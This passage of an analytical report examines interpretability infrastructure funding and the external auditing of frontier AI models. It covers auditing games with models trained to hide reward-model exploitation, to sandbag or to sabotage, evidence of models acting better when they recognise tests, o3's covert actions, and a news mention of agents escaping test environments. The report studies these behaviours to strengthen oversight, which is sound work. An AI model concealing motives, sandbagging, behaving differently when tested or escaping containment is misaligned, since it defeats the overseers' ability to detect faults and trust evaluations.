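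NAIRR's official goals include advancing interpretability, and NSF already counts NDIF among the projects using its resources. The new centre's job includes moving suitable parts of the pilot programme into permanent infrastructure, so it is an obvious candidate to support NDIF after April 2028. But $7 million a year for coordination and training won't buy many GPUs, and Congress had not authorised a full-scale NAIRR when NSF invited bids for the centre in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*.

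In another programme, NSF committed $83 million in 2026 to data systems for research. Part of the money will turn the National Science Data Fabric, a pilot that connects scientists to data stored in many places, into a national service. NDIF needs the same kind of award. Outside the US, Britain's AI Security Institute launched a fund of more than £15 million for alignment research in 2025, with Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business among its backers. The fund covers interpretability, among other subjects, but its grants pay for research projects, not for keeping a service open.

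The general requests for more computing and research money have had some success, but no government appears to have created a lasting fund for interpretability infrastructure, and the proposed standards working group does not seem to exist. NDIF's grant, still the largest public award for such a service, predates both proposals.

### Dependence on the companies being studied

AI companies supply much of what outside researchers work with. They publish the models that NDIF runs and many of the dictionaries and tools that Neuronpedia hosts. NAIRR's private partners include OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026).

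A company can influence what researchers study without interfering with their results. It can choose which models to release, and when. If it pays for dictionaries of one model family, students will write papers about that family because the hard work is already done. Because the company can also stop giving, a team that expects to ask it for computing credits next year may hesitate to publish something embarrassing about its models, even if the company would never have held it against them.

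Gifts of finished, open files carry the least risk. Google can't withdraw the copies of Gemma Scope that others have downloaded, and researchers can test the files' quality. Annual donations and computing credits give a company more influence because the recipient needs them again the next year. Access to a closed model gives a company the most influence because no one else can supply it.

Services can reduce the problem without refusing the money. They can publish the value of every gift, including computing time, and limit how much of the budget any one developer provides. Several companies could pay into a common fund for a fixed number of years and let an independent board distribute it, so that no recipient has to please a particular donor. A company that gives away a tool can also hand over control of it, as Anthropic did with Petri.

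Government money has its own risks. In April 2025, NSF began cancelling many grants that officials considered too focused on diversity, including some on detecting deepfakes and on aspects of AI. A service that studied only open-weight models with money from one agency could be independent of every AI company but still close within months if the agency withdrew its funding. NDIF's safest course would be to keep NSF as a main funder, bring in foundations and foreign institutions before the grant ends, and keep each funder's money in a separate account, so that donations would still be available if the government cancelled the grant.

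## What auditors find when they can see inside a model

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that outside auditors can't examine an AI model rigorously if they see only its outputs. As far as the public knew, auditors of the leading models saw little more than outputs at the time. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested parts of this argument. The results support it fairly well for training data and fine-tuning, but less clearly for reading activations.

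### The argument against output-only audits

A language model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so testing its outputs can reveal a failure but can't rule one out. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who sees only outputs can just compare the model's answers across a limited set of conversations, but one who also sees activations can train a classifier on them to guess whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the model probably hasn't kept the information and so can't act on it, although a classifier can miss information that the model stores in a complicated way.

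Access to gradients helps auditors use software to find prompts that make a model fail, usually much faster than trial and error. Fine-tuning can bring back dangerous abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed. Training data and documents help auditors trace a fault to its source.

The paper surveyed what each kind of access makes possible, but did not compare auditors who had it with auditors who didn't. Some of its authors also had a stake in wider access. Three worked for Apollo Research, which audits models, and David Bau directs NDIF.

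### A game with a known answer

In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden flaw into a model, and people who don't know what the flaw is try to find it. Because the first team knows the answer, it can score the others.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had a hidden motive. It was trained to exploit the errors of reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which claimed that all reward models share 52 preferences, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. An auditor could easily notice chocolate in a recipe where it didn't belong, but had to work out what linked it to dozens of other strange habits.

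Three of the four teams found the motive. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages. This result fits the argument against audits that examine only a model's outputs, but it can't show whether the weights or the data mattered more, because the successful teams had both.

### Training data

Later games with the same model used AI agents as auditors, so researchers could repeat the audit many times with different tools. Anthropic developed such agents partly for its own safety tests. Its *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) also describes a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.

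Agents could find the hidden motive with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on data without them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that the first autoencoder may have been little more than a complicated way to search the training data.

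Searching the data directly worked very well in their own version of the game. Agents that could search only data from the first stage of training often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents with data from every stage did worse, because they expected the cause to lie in the later stages and mostly searched there.

Training data was so useful partly because the researchers had written documents that explicitly described the flaw. Anthropic notes that a real flaw might come from extremely rare data, or from no specific data at all. An auditor would then have much less to search for.

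### Reading activations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether an agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could find the motive without any training data. The agent talked to the model and used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns activations into written explanations. In a typical successful run, it got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found an explanation describing this as a known bias of reward models. According to Anthropic, agents succeeded in 12–15% of runs with the NLA and in less than 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

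This is a real improvement, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time, so a clean result from such an audit would mean very little. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive of this kind. If the audit finds such motives 13% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance only to:

0.1 × 0.87 / (0.1 × 0.87 + 0.9) = 8.8%

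Repeating the audit would help. If runs succeeded independently, ten runs would have a 75% chance of at least one success. But runs with the same agent and tool may well fail for the same reasons, and the auditor of a real model would have to recognise which of the ten reports was correct.

The conditions of the game were also favourable, because the researchers trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the motive behind them. The NLA mainly helped the agent connect a habit to its cause. It didn't significantly increase the number of habits the agent found.

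Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to have the same motive. Two output-only methods had revealed something about the motive in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model, but they revealed almost nothing in this one. A feature in a published sparse autoencoder became active when the model followed its odd preferences, but that feature also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects. The team didn't run an auditing game, so it's unclear whether an auditor who saw this feature would have guessed the motive.

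In real audits, activations have been most useful for suggesting where to look. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the NLA's explanations and found references to the other language long before the model switched to it. They suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and they then found such examples in the training data. An outsider with access to the activations but not the training data could have formed the same suspicion but not confirmed it.

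### Where output-only methods did better

The broadest comparison so far favours output-only methods. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two ways to train in each behaviour and two ways to train the model not to admit to it. An AI agent then investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

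The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the models. With the three tools that helped most, it succeeded in 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% of runs. All three tools used only the models' outputs. In each, a helper model wrote many varied prompts and gave the agent all the answers at once.

Tools that used activations helped with only some of the models. In the group that was easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, while the best output-only tool reached 86.6%. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered the rate by about 4 percentage points. One tool, which changed the models' activations to steer them towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models then often reported faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

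Two examples show how much the best tool depends on the flaw:

- One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. In one version, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. A tool that describes activations in words raised this to 14, and two output-only tools raised it to 15.
- Other models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No tool that used activations helped the agent find this, but one output-only tool led to success in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another.

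Some of the failures came from the agent rather than the tools. For a model that faked solutions to programming tests, the sparse autoencoder pointed to features for programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. A more capable agent, or a person, might have made better use of the same evidence.

The comparison also puts tools that read activations at a disadvantage. Three of them used activations from the same kind of generic prompts, so they could easily miss a behaviour that appears only in particular situations. And the best output-only tools needed more control over the model than an ordinary customer may have. For example, one had the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, which many commercial services don't allow.

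However, these models may be unusually easy to audit from the inside. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model for one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its activations. A flaw that emerges gradually during ordinary training might leave less obvious traces. In the hardest group of models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points over chatting alone.

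Models that don't hide a flaw are much easier to catch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit on three models they had trained to sabotage the company but not to hide the sabotage. A person working with an AI agent identified all three and didn't flag either of two harmless models.

### Fine-tuning and time

The UK AI Security Institute ran a game about sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. Sandbagging matters because developers decide on safeguards partly by testing for dangerous abilities. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). The team also gave some of the models odd but harmless habits, to see whether the auditors would raise false alarms.

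The auditors had 160 person-hours to read outputs, try prompts and examine activations, then another 80 in which they could also fine-tune the models. The table shows how likely they thought it was that each model sandbagged.

| Model | Truth | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
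| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

To be right, the auditors had to give a sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and a harmless one no more than 50%. They got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. If they had answered 50% for every model, they would have got three right.

The models' outputs badly misled the auditors. In the first phase, they were confident that only Cedar was fit for release. Yew was a small, harmless model with extra layers that did nothing. Those layers made it look larger, so the auditors expected more from it and its ordinary mistakes looked deliberate.

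Activations contained a better signal, which the auditors didn't trust. Probes they had trained to detect signs of deception gave Cedar high scores on many tests. But the probes also reacted to harmless behavior in other models, and the auditors had no reliable way to tell it from deception. Access to activations therefore did little to help them judge Cedar, even though the probe scores pointed to the right answer.

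Fine-tuning worked much better. The auditors trained as many models as they had time for, each on a single correct solution to a test question, and checked how much each model's score on that test rose. Cedar's scores rose sharply, which allowed the auditors to identify it. But harmless models can improve too. Baobab's score on a science exam rose by 10 percentage points, so the auditors continued to suspect it.

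The method is therefore more reliable for restoring a hidden ability than for proving that a model was hiding it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use it to restore hidden abilities, but caution that their sandbagging models, which performed normally when given a password, may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for its own reasons.

More time would probably have changed the result. The auditors didn't manage to fine-tune Oak on the one test where it sandbagged. When the teams did this after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 points, which they believe would have been enough to catch it. They also think fine-tuning Yew would have reduced the suspicion of it. But no experiment varied time alone, because the auditors got their extra 80 hours together with permission to fine-tune.

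The game had only one team of auditors and too few models to give a reliable success rate for any method. Output-only methods also did better in an easier practice game. In 40 person-hours, the auditors caught one of two sandbagging models, became somewhat suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It weakens output-only tests because a model may behave better when it recognises one. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *p* of the situations it takes to be real and a share *q* of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises a share *w* of the tests, auditors will observe misbehaviour at the rate:

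*r* = *wq* + (1 − *w*)*p*

With *p* = 10%, *q* = 0 and *w* = 80%, auditors would see misbehaviour in 2% of tests. Customers would see it in nearly 10% of comparable real situations, as long as the model rarely mistook those situations for tests.

Auditors can read a model's answers and written reasoning for signs that it knows it is being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) cites figures for Claude Mythos Preview, which voiced awareness of being tested in 0.8% of cases and showed unvoiced awareness in 6.5%.

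These figures come from the model's system card, the safety report that Anthropic published with it. The company ran simulated conversations and removed those that openly mentioned testing. It then used the half of an NLA that writes explanations to read the model's activations just before each of its turns. The system card found some awareness in 7.6% of turns, and *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary, gives the full breakdown:

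| Sign of awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous | 9.4% |
| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the text only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

The model therefore voiced awareness in 1.1% of turns, not 0.8%. The explanations also missed this awareness in about three quarters of those turns. One likely reason is that they covered only the moment before the model began to write, so they would miss any later recognition. So the true rate of unvoiced awareness could be higher than 6.5%.

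False alarms could instead make the figure too high, since an NLA sometimes invents details. Anthropic checked for this in about 2,700 turns from its staff's coding sessions and found signs of awareness in only seven. But false alarms may be more common in tense situations like those in the tests. A second method, a probe, agreed only weakly with the explanations.

Measurements of Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar gap. Anthropic reports that in a test of destructive coding, the explanations contained signs of awareness of being tested in 16% of cases, although the model never voiced any. The figure was 26% for a popular set of programming problems and under 1% for real conversations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to make them more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11 tests. They recommend using the measure only to compare tests, because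 a score of 20% doesn't mean that the model recognises it is being tested 20% of the time.

Auditors could also ask the model afterwards whether a conversation was a test, which requires no access to its internals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this might work but warn that a deceptive model could lie. The question might also prompt the model to notice clues it had missed earlier.

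### How much awareness changes behaviour

A model's awareness of being tested matters for safety only if it affects what the model does. The clearest evidence that it does comes from Apollo Research's work with OpenAI on the o3 model. Removing remarks about being tested from o3's written reasoning raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor could repeat this experiment without seeing any activations, but would need permission to read and edit the model's reasoning, which companies generally don't give customers.

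Anthropic also tested unvoiced awareness by weakening the activation patterns linked to it in an early version of Mythos Preview. The model then misbehaved moderately more often, mainly by helping people with harmful requests. Deception increased only slightly, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with its awareness weakened, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did normally.

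Output-only tests therefore made these models look better than they were, but the models probably didn't have a completely different character underneath. The gap could be larger in later models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 still described rates of awareness as significant and "not always verbalized".

### Which results outsiders can check

Most of the evidence that activations reveal something useful about frontier models comes from a developer studying its own models. The research that favours other methods is easier to check because it used open-weight models.

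| Finding | Who ran the experiment | Can outsiders repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Three of four teams found a hidden motive | Anthropic, on its own model | Only on the open version |
| An NLA raised success from under 3% to 12–15% | Anthropic, on its own model | Not on the same model |
| Claude models had unvoiced awareness of tests | Anthropic, on its own models | No |
| Weakening awareness increased misbehaviour | Anthropic, on its own model | No |
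| Editing o3's reasoning changed its behaviour | Apollo Research and OpenAI | Only with OpenAI's help |
| Output-only tools did best on 56 models | Mainly researchers linked to Anthropic, on Llama | Yes |
| Fine-tuning exposed a sandbagging model | Mainly the UK AI Security Institute, on open models | Yes |

No outside group appears to have repeated the experiments on Claude. Apollo Research argues for more access by citing Anthropic's awareness figures, which it could not measure itself.

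Outsiders could still test the NLA result with the public NLA for Llama 3.3 70B, since the open version of the original game and the 56 models in AuditBench were both built from that model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs seem to work on further-trained versions of the same model, although they didn't study this carefully. A university group could give an auditing agent the NLA and compare the NLA with the best output-only tools on all 56 models, without asking any company for access.

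## The access that auditors are granted by companies and law

An auditor who wants to examine a closed model needs either the developer's agreement or a law that makes it cooperate. Most audits so far have depended on agreement, and the terms vary widely. One auditor may get a few days to prompt a model, while another spends eleven weeks going through the company's internal data.

### Three levels of access

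*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Jacob Charnock and four co-authors, describes evaluators' access along three dimensions: what they can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. It combines these dimensions into three access levels (AL1 to AL3), each including everything in the level below.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
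|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Outputs and written reasoning; versions from earlier in training or without safety training; safety filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; probabilities of possible next words; the filters' responses | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator defines; the filters themselves |
| Information | Outline of the training data; the model's standing instructions; list of safeguards; company statements about its own tests | Deployment settings; detailed account of the company's test methods | Detailed breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts |
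| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |

The paper's list of what AL2 access includes doesn't mention activations, even though AL2 is supposed to be the grey-box level and the paper elsewhere counts some activations as grey-box access. An auditor with AL2 access could still fine-tune a model to look for hidden abilities, the method that exposed Cedar in the British sandbagging game, but couldn't train a probe or use a natural language autoencoder. Only AL3 clearly allows interpretability work.

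More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. If a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who sees only outputs needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator who also sees the probability the model assigns to each word can multiply these probabilities and calculate the same 1 in 10,000 from a single run, as long as they know which wording to check. Charnock and colleagues warn that such substitution has limits. Extensive internal documents are of little use to someone with three days to read them, and documentation cannot replace activations in a search for a hidden backdoor.

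### Assurance levels and AEF-1

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far other people can rely on an auditor's conclusions, whereas access levels describe what the auditor is given access to.

| | Typical length | Access | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Outputs, reasoning and next-word scores for one system | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
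| AAL-2 | Months | Some internals, internal documents, staff interviews | Undisclosed models, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All internals of all models, training data, any company process | Tampering with the auditors' monitoring, collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, plus surprise inspections and hardware checks | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

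Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 the highest level in current practice and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

The two scales can give very different results for the same audit. An auditor given access to every activation of one model for five weeks would have AL3 access to it. But the company might be using a second, more dangerous model internally, and the auditor would have no way of knowing, so the audit would give only limited assurance about the company. For this reason, AAL-3 and AAL-4 cover the whole company. AAL-4 is meant to be strong enough to verify compliance with a treaty between countries that distrust each other.

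AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for an external evaluation and has no levels. Charnock and colleagues quote it as requiring "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The access required therefore depends on the claim. Outputs may be enough to report how often a model refuses dangerous requests, but an auditor who wants to say that a model doesn't secretly recognise tests would have a good case for access to activations. AEF-1 also requires that an evaluator's pay not depend on the results and that the evaluator disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.

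### How real audits compare

Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. That was too short to qualify as AL1 access, regardless of what else Anthropic gave them. Apollo was concerned that the model's low rates of deception might reflect its awareness of being tested, a possibility that is hard to investigate in a few days.

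When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it sent the company an "assurance checklist" of questions about the model. Even this small amount of information made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR had to take OpenAI's answers on trust, which is normal at AL1.

A 2026 pilot came closer to meeting AL1 in full. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would deliberately cause harm. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning.

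- **Model access:** AL1, because METR saw outputs and reasoning but apparently no activations.
- **Information:** at least AL1 and partly higher, because the companies shared non-public evidence about how they control their agents.
- **Time:** AL1, if METR had the models for the whole assessment window from February 16 to March 16, which contains 21 weekdays.

The pilot therefore rates as AL1 overall, although it covered unreleased models that most evaluators never see.

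### Whether any outsider has had the internals

There is no public record of an outside auditor receiving the activations or weights of a closed frontier model. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that external evaluators had not yet tried white-box access to closed models. Apollo was still asking for activations in May.

The arrangement most likely to change this began in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the team's six members have company computers and office space, and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. If those assessors can read Claude's activations, METR's staff may be able to as well, but Anthropic's announcement mentions neither activations nor weights.

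Governments may get more access through private arrangements. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and US government institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with details of known weaknesses. This is more than most evaluators get, but it covers the safeguards around a model, not the activations inside it.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's 2026 study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the best-documented case of an auditor with deep access to a company. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the study between August 12 and October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal test scores, computing records, staffing data and surveys. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026)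 points out that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

The study resembles an AAL-2 audit in its length and its use of interviews and internal records. But AAL-2 also requires grey-box access to models, which METR doesn't seem to have had, and the study covered only one of the company's risks.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. However, readers can't check most of the reasoning. According to the report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely state its main conclusions and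 say whether they depended on redacted material. It also published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

The private evidence made a difference. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports on a less certain private version, which gave a central estimate of just under 2 and described a figure above 2 as plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the company had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. Someone with only the public report could hardly have reached that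 second conclusion.

Redactions under earlier agreements were less disputed. When OpenAI reviewed the GPT-5 evaluation, it removed details of the checklist and some long extracts of the model's reasoning, but Lucas Sato of METR said this did not affect the conclusions. In the pilot with four companies, METR wrote a private report for each one, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could publish, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR reported no important redactions there beyond those it noted. Redaction is likely to become a bigger problem as access improves, because companies will have more to hide when auditors learn more.

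Terms like METR's would be a problem for audits of internals. If an auditor found that a feature linked to deception was active during a safety test, the company could remove the feature's name, its values and the test prompts, leaving the public with only a one-sentence conclusion. Contracts should therefore settle access and publication separately. A second auditor with the same access could check the evidence without making it public.

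Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, has a more basic objection to relying on confidential audits. Financial auditors check standardised claims by settled methods, but AI companies make no such claims about the risk of losing control of their models, and there is no agreed way to measure it. Experts who disagree about what the evidence means need to see it, so an auditor's private judgement is a poor basis for safety standards. This applies especially to activations, since researchers still disagree about how to interpret them.

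### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Its Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show compliance, is the most explicit about access to internals. Appendix 3.4 says evaluation teams need adequate access, including to activations, gradients and logits (the raw scores for possible next words) "as appropriate". Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) interprets this as a rule for in-house evaluators.

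Appendix 3.5 also asks companies to use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. How much of the in-house access these evaluators should get is open to interpretation. Charnock and colleagues think that black-box access for 20 working days would currently meet the Code's minimum, and that access to activations would go beyond the state of the art. Apollo wants official guidelines to define the state of the art more generously. The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

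The Commission has stronger powers under Article 92 of the AI Act. It can evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk, or to judge compliance when the company's documents are not enough. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The article doesn't mention weights or activations, but its wording is probably broad enough to include a service for reading activations. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine a company that refuses, up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

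So far, the Commission seems to have asked for information rather than access. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about how they contain and test their models, after AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could begin that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission may be unable to inspect a model until the company puts it on the market.

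US state laws mainly require documents from developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and disclose how far they used third-party evaluators. It doesn't require an external audit or give auditors any right to access a model. Companies may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe the kind of information they removed, explain why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach.

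At the federal level, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence set out voluntary commitments in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their first auditors before those standards exist. Public accounts of the accord don't describe what the auditors will be able to see.

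| | Who has to comply | Outside evaluators | Does it reach internals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed | Expected, with exceptions | Yes for in-house teams, where appropriate; unclear for outsiders |
| AI Act, Article 92 | Developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU | The Commission or its experts | Probably, if the Commission asks |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Optional, but companies must disclose their role | No, only documents |
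| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Optional | No, only documents |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Yes, by December 31, 2026 | Not stated publicly |

### The same access as in-house testers

Apollo Research proposes that when a company's own testers use a kind of access, external evaluators should get something that works equally well. The company could refuse only by showing that the evaluators don't need it or that an alternative is just as good. For example, an outside evaluator could repeat Anthropic's experiment on test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview by sending prompts to the altered model, without receiving its weights.

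The rule does not need updating when methods change. It also makes it harder for a company to rely on evidence from internals that nobody else can check.

A rule of equal access alone would reward companies that never look inside their models, since they would owe auditors nothing. Apollo therefore also proposes a minimum that every company should provide: raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools, and activations. Even with the same tools, an outsider may have only a few weeks with a model, while in-house testers can follow it through months of training.

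Apollo sells evaluations, so it would benefit from the rule, which it proposed with AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing. The evidence that activations improve audits is mixed, as output-only tools did better in the broadest comparison. But the rule applies only where the company itself found a kind of access worth using, so it doesn't assume that activations are always useful.

Companies have three main objections:

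- **Cost.** Developers need staff to set up secure access and answer questions, and Charnock and colleagues note that the people who could do this may have no time. The fees themselves are a weaker objection. Even several million dollars a year is a small part of what it costs to develop a frontier model.
- **Delay.** Twenty working days is four weeks, almost a third of the 93-day lead that the best closed models had over the best open-weight one in early December. The model may also change during those weeks, so that the company releases a different version from the one the auditors tested. Auditors who work inside the company throughout the year, as METR's team has begun to do, can start before the release date is near.
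- **Secrecy.** An auditor who works for several developers could carry ideas from one to another, and attackers could target the auditor instead of the company. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for using public models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they got no sensitive information. Access on the developer's own machines would reduce this risk, because the auditor wouldn't have to store the activations.

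The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, supports outside assessments as a complement to internal ones "in appropriate contexts". That wording leaves companies to decide when an assessment is appropriate, whereas Apollo's rule would require them to justify refusing one.

Delay is the most serious of these objections, because a company that waits for its auditors can lose customers to one that doesn't. A rule that applied to every frontier developer would remove most of that disadvantage.

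### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, and the arrangement has a poor history. Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's misleading accounts, earned more from consulting for Enron in 2000 than from auditing it. Companies still pay for their audits, but after Enron collapsed, the US created a public board to inspect audit firms and banned the firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

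AI auditing has no such board yet. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends creating one, along with waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. It also notes that financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their fees. Specialist AI auditors would struggle to keep each client below that share. A firm that audited all six signatories of the White House accord for equal fees, and had no other clients, would get about 17% of its income from each.

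Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. One of its evaluators is the consulting firm Accenture, which has partnered with Anthropic since December 2025 to bring Claude to business customers and so has a commercial interest in Claude's success. The rules for financial auditors were meant to limit this kind of tie, though it doesn't make Accenture's findings wrong.

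METR took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn study, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR still depends on the company for access, but has not lost it so far over harsh findings. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. METR began its eleven-week study at the company three months later. This is encouraging, but it covers only one auditor and one company, and Anthropic could still end the arrangement.

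As with shared research services, a common fund could keep auditors from depending on one company's money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into one, with the Frontier Model Forum raising the first contributions. Since the Forum represents the companies, somebody else would have to assign auditors to models. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require that someone other than the audited company pay the auditor, and they wanted progress towards alternative sources of payment by the end of 2026. The six companies in the accord are instead hiring their own auditors. Of the rules described here, only Article 92 lets someone other than the developer choose who examines a model.

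## Protecting a model while outsiders inspect it

In February 2023, Meta released the weights of LLaMA, its new family of language models, to researchers it approved case by case. Within days, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them. The largest version had 65 billion weights, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. At 16 bits per weight, that is about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the company's approach.

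In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta whether it had considered offering an API or a limited test environment on its own machines instead of releasing the model's files. With either, Meta could have cut off a user who broke the rules. Once it had shared the files, it depended on every recipient to protect them and couldn't take a copy back. But an ordinary API would have hidden the models' internals from researchers. Companies that want outsiders to study internals need safeguards that allow more access than an API does without releasing the weights.

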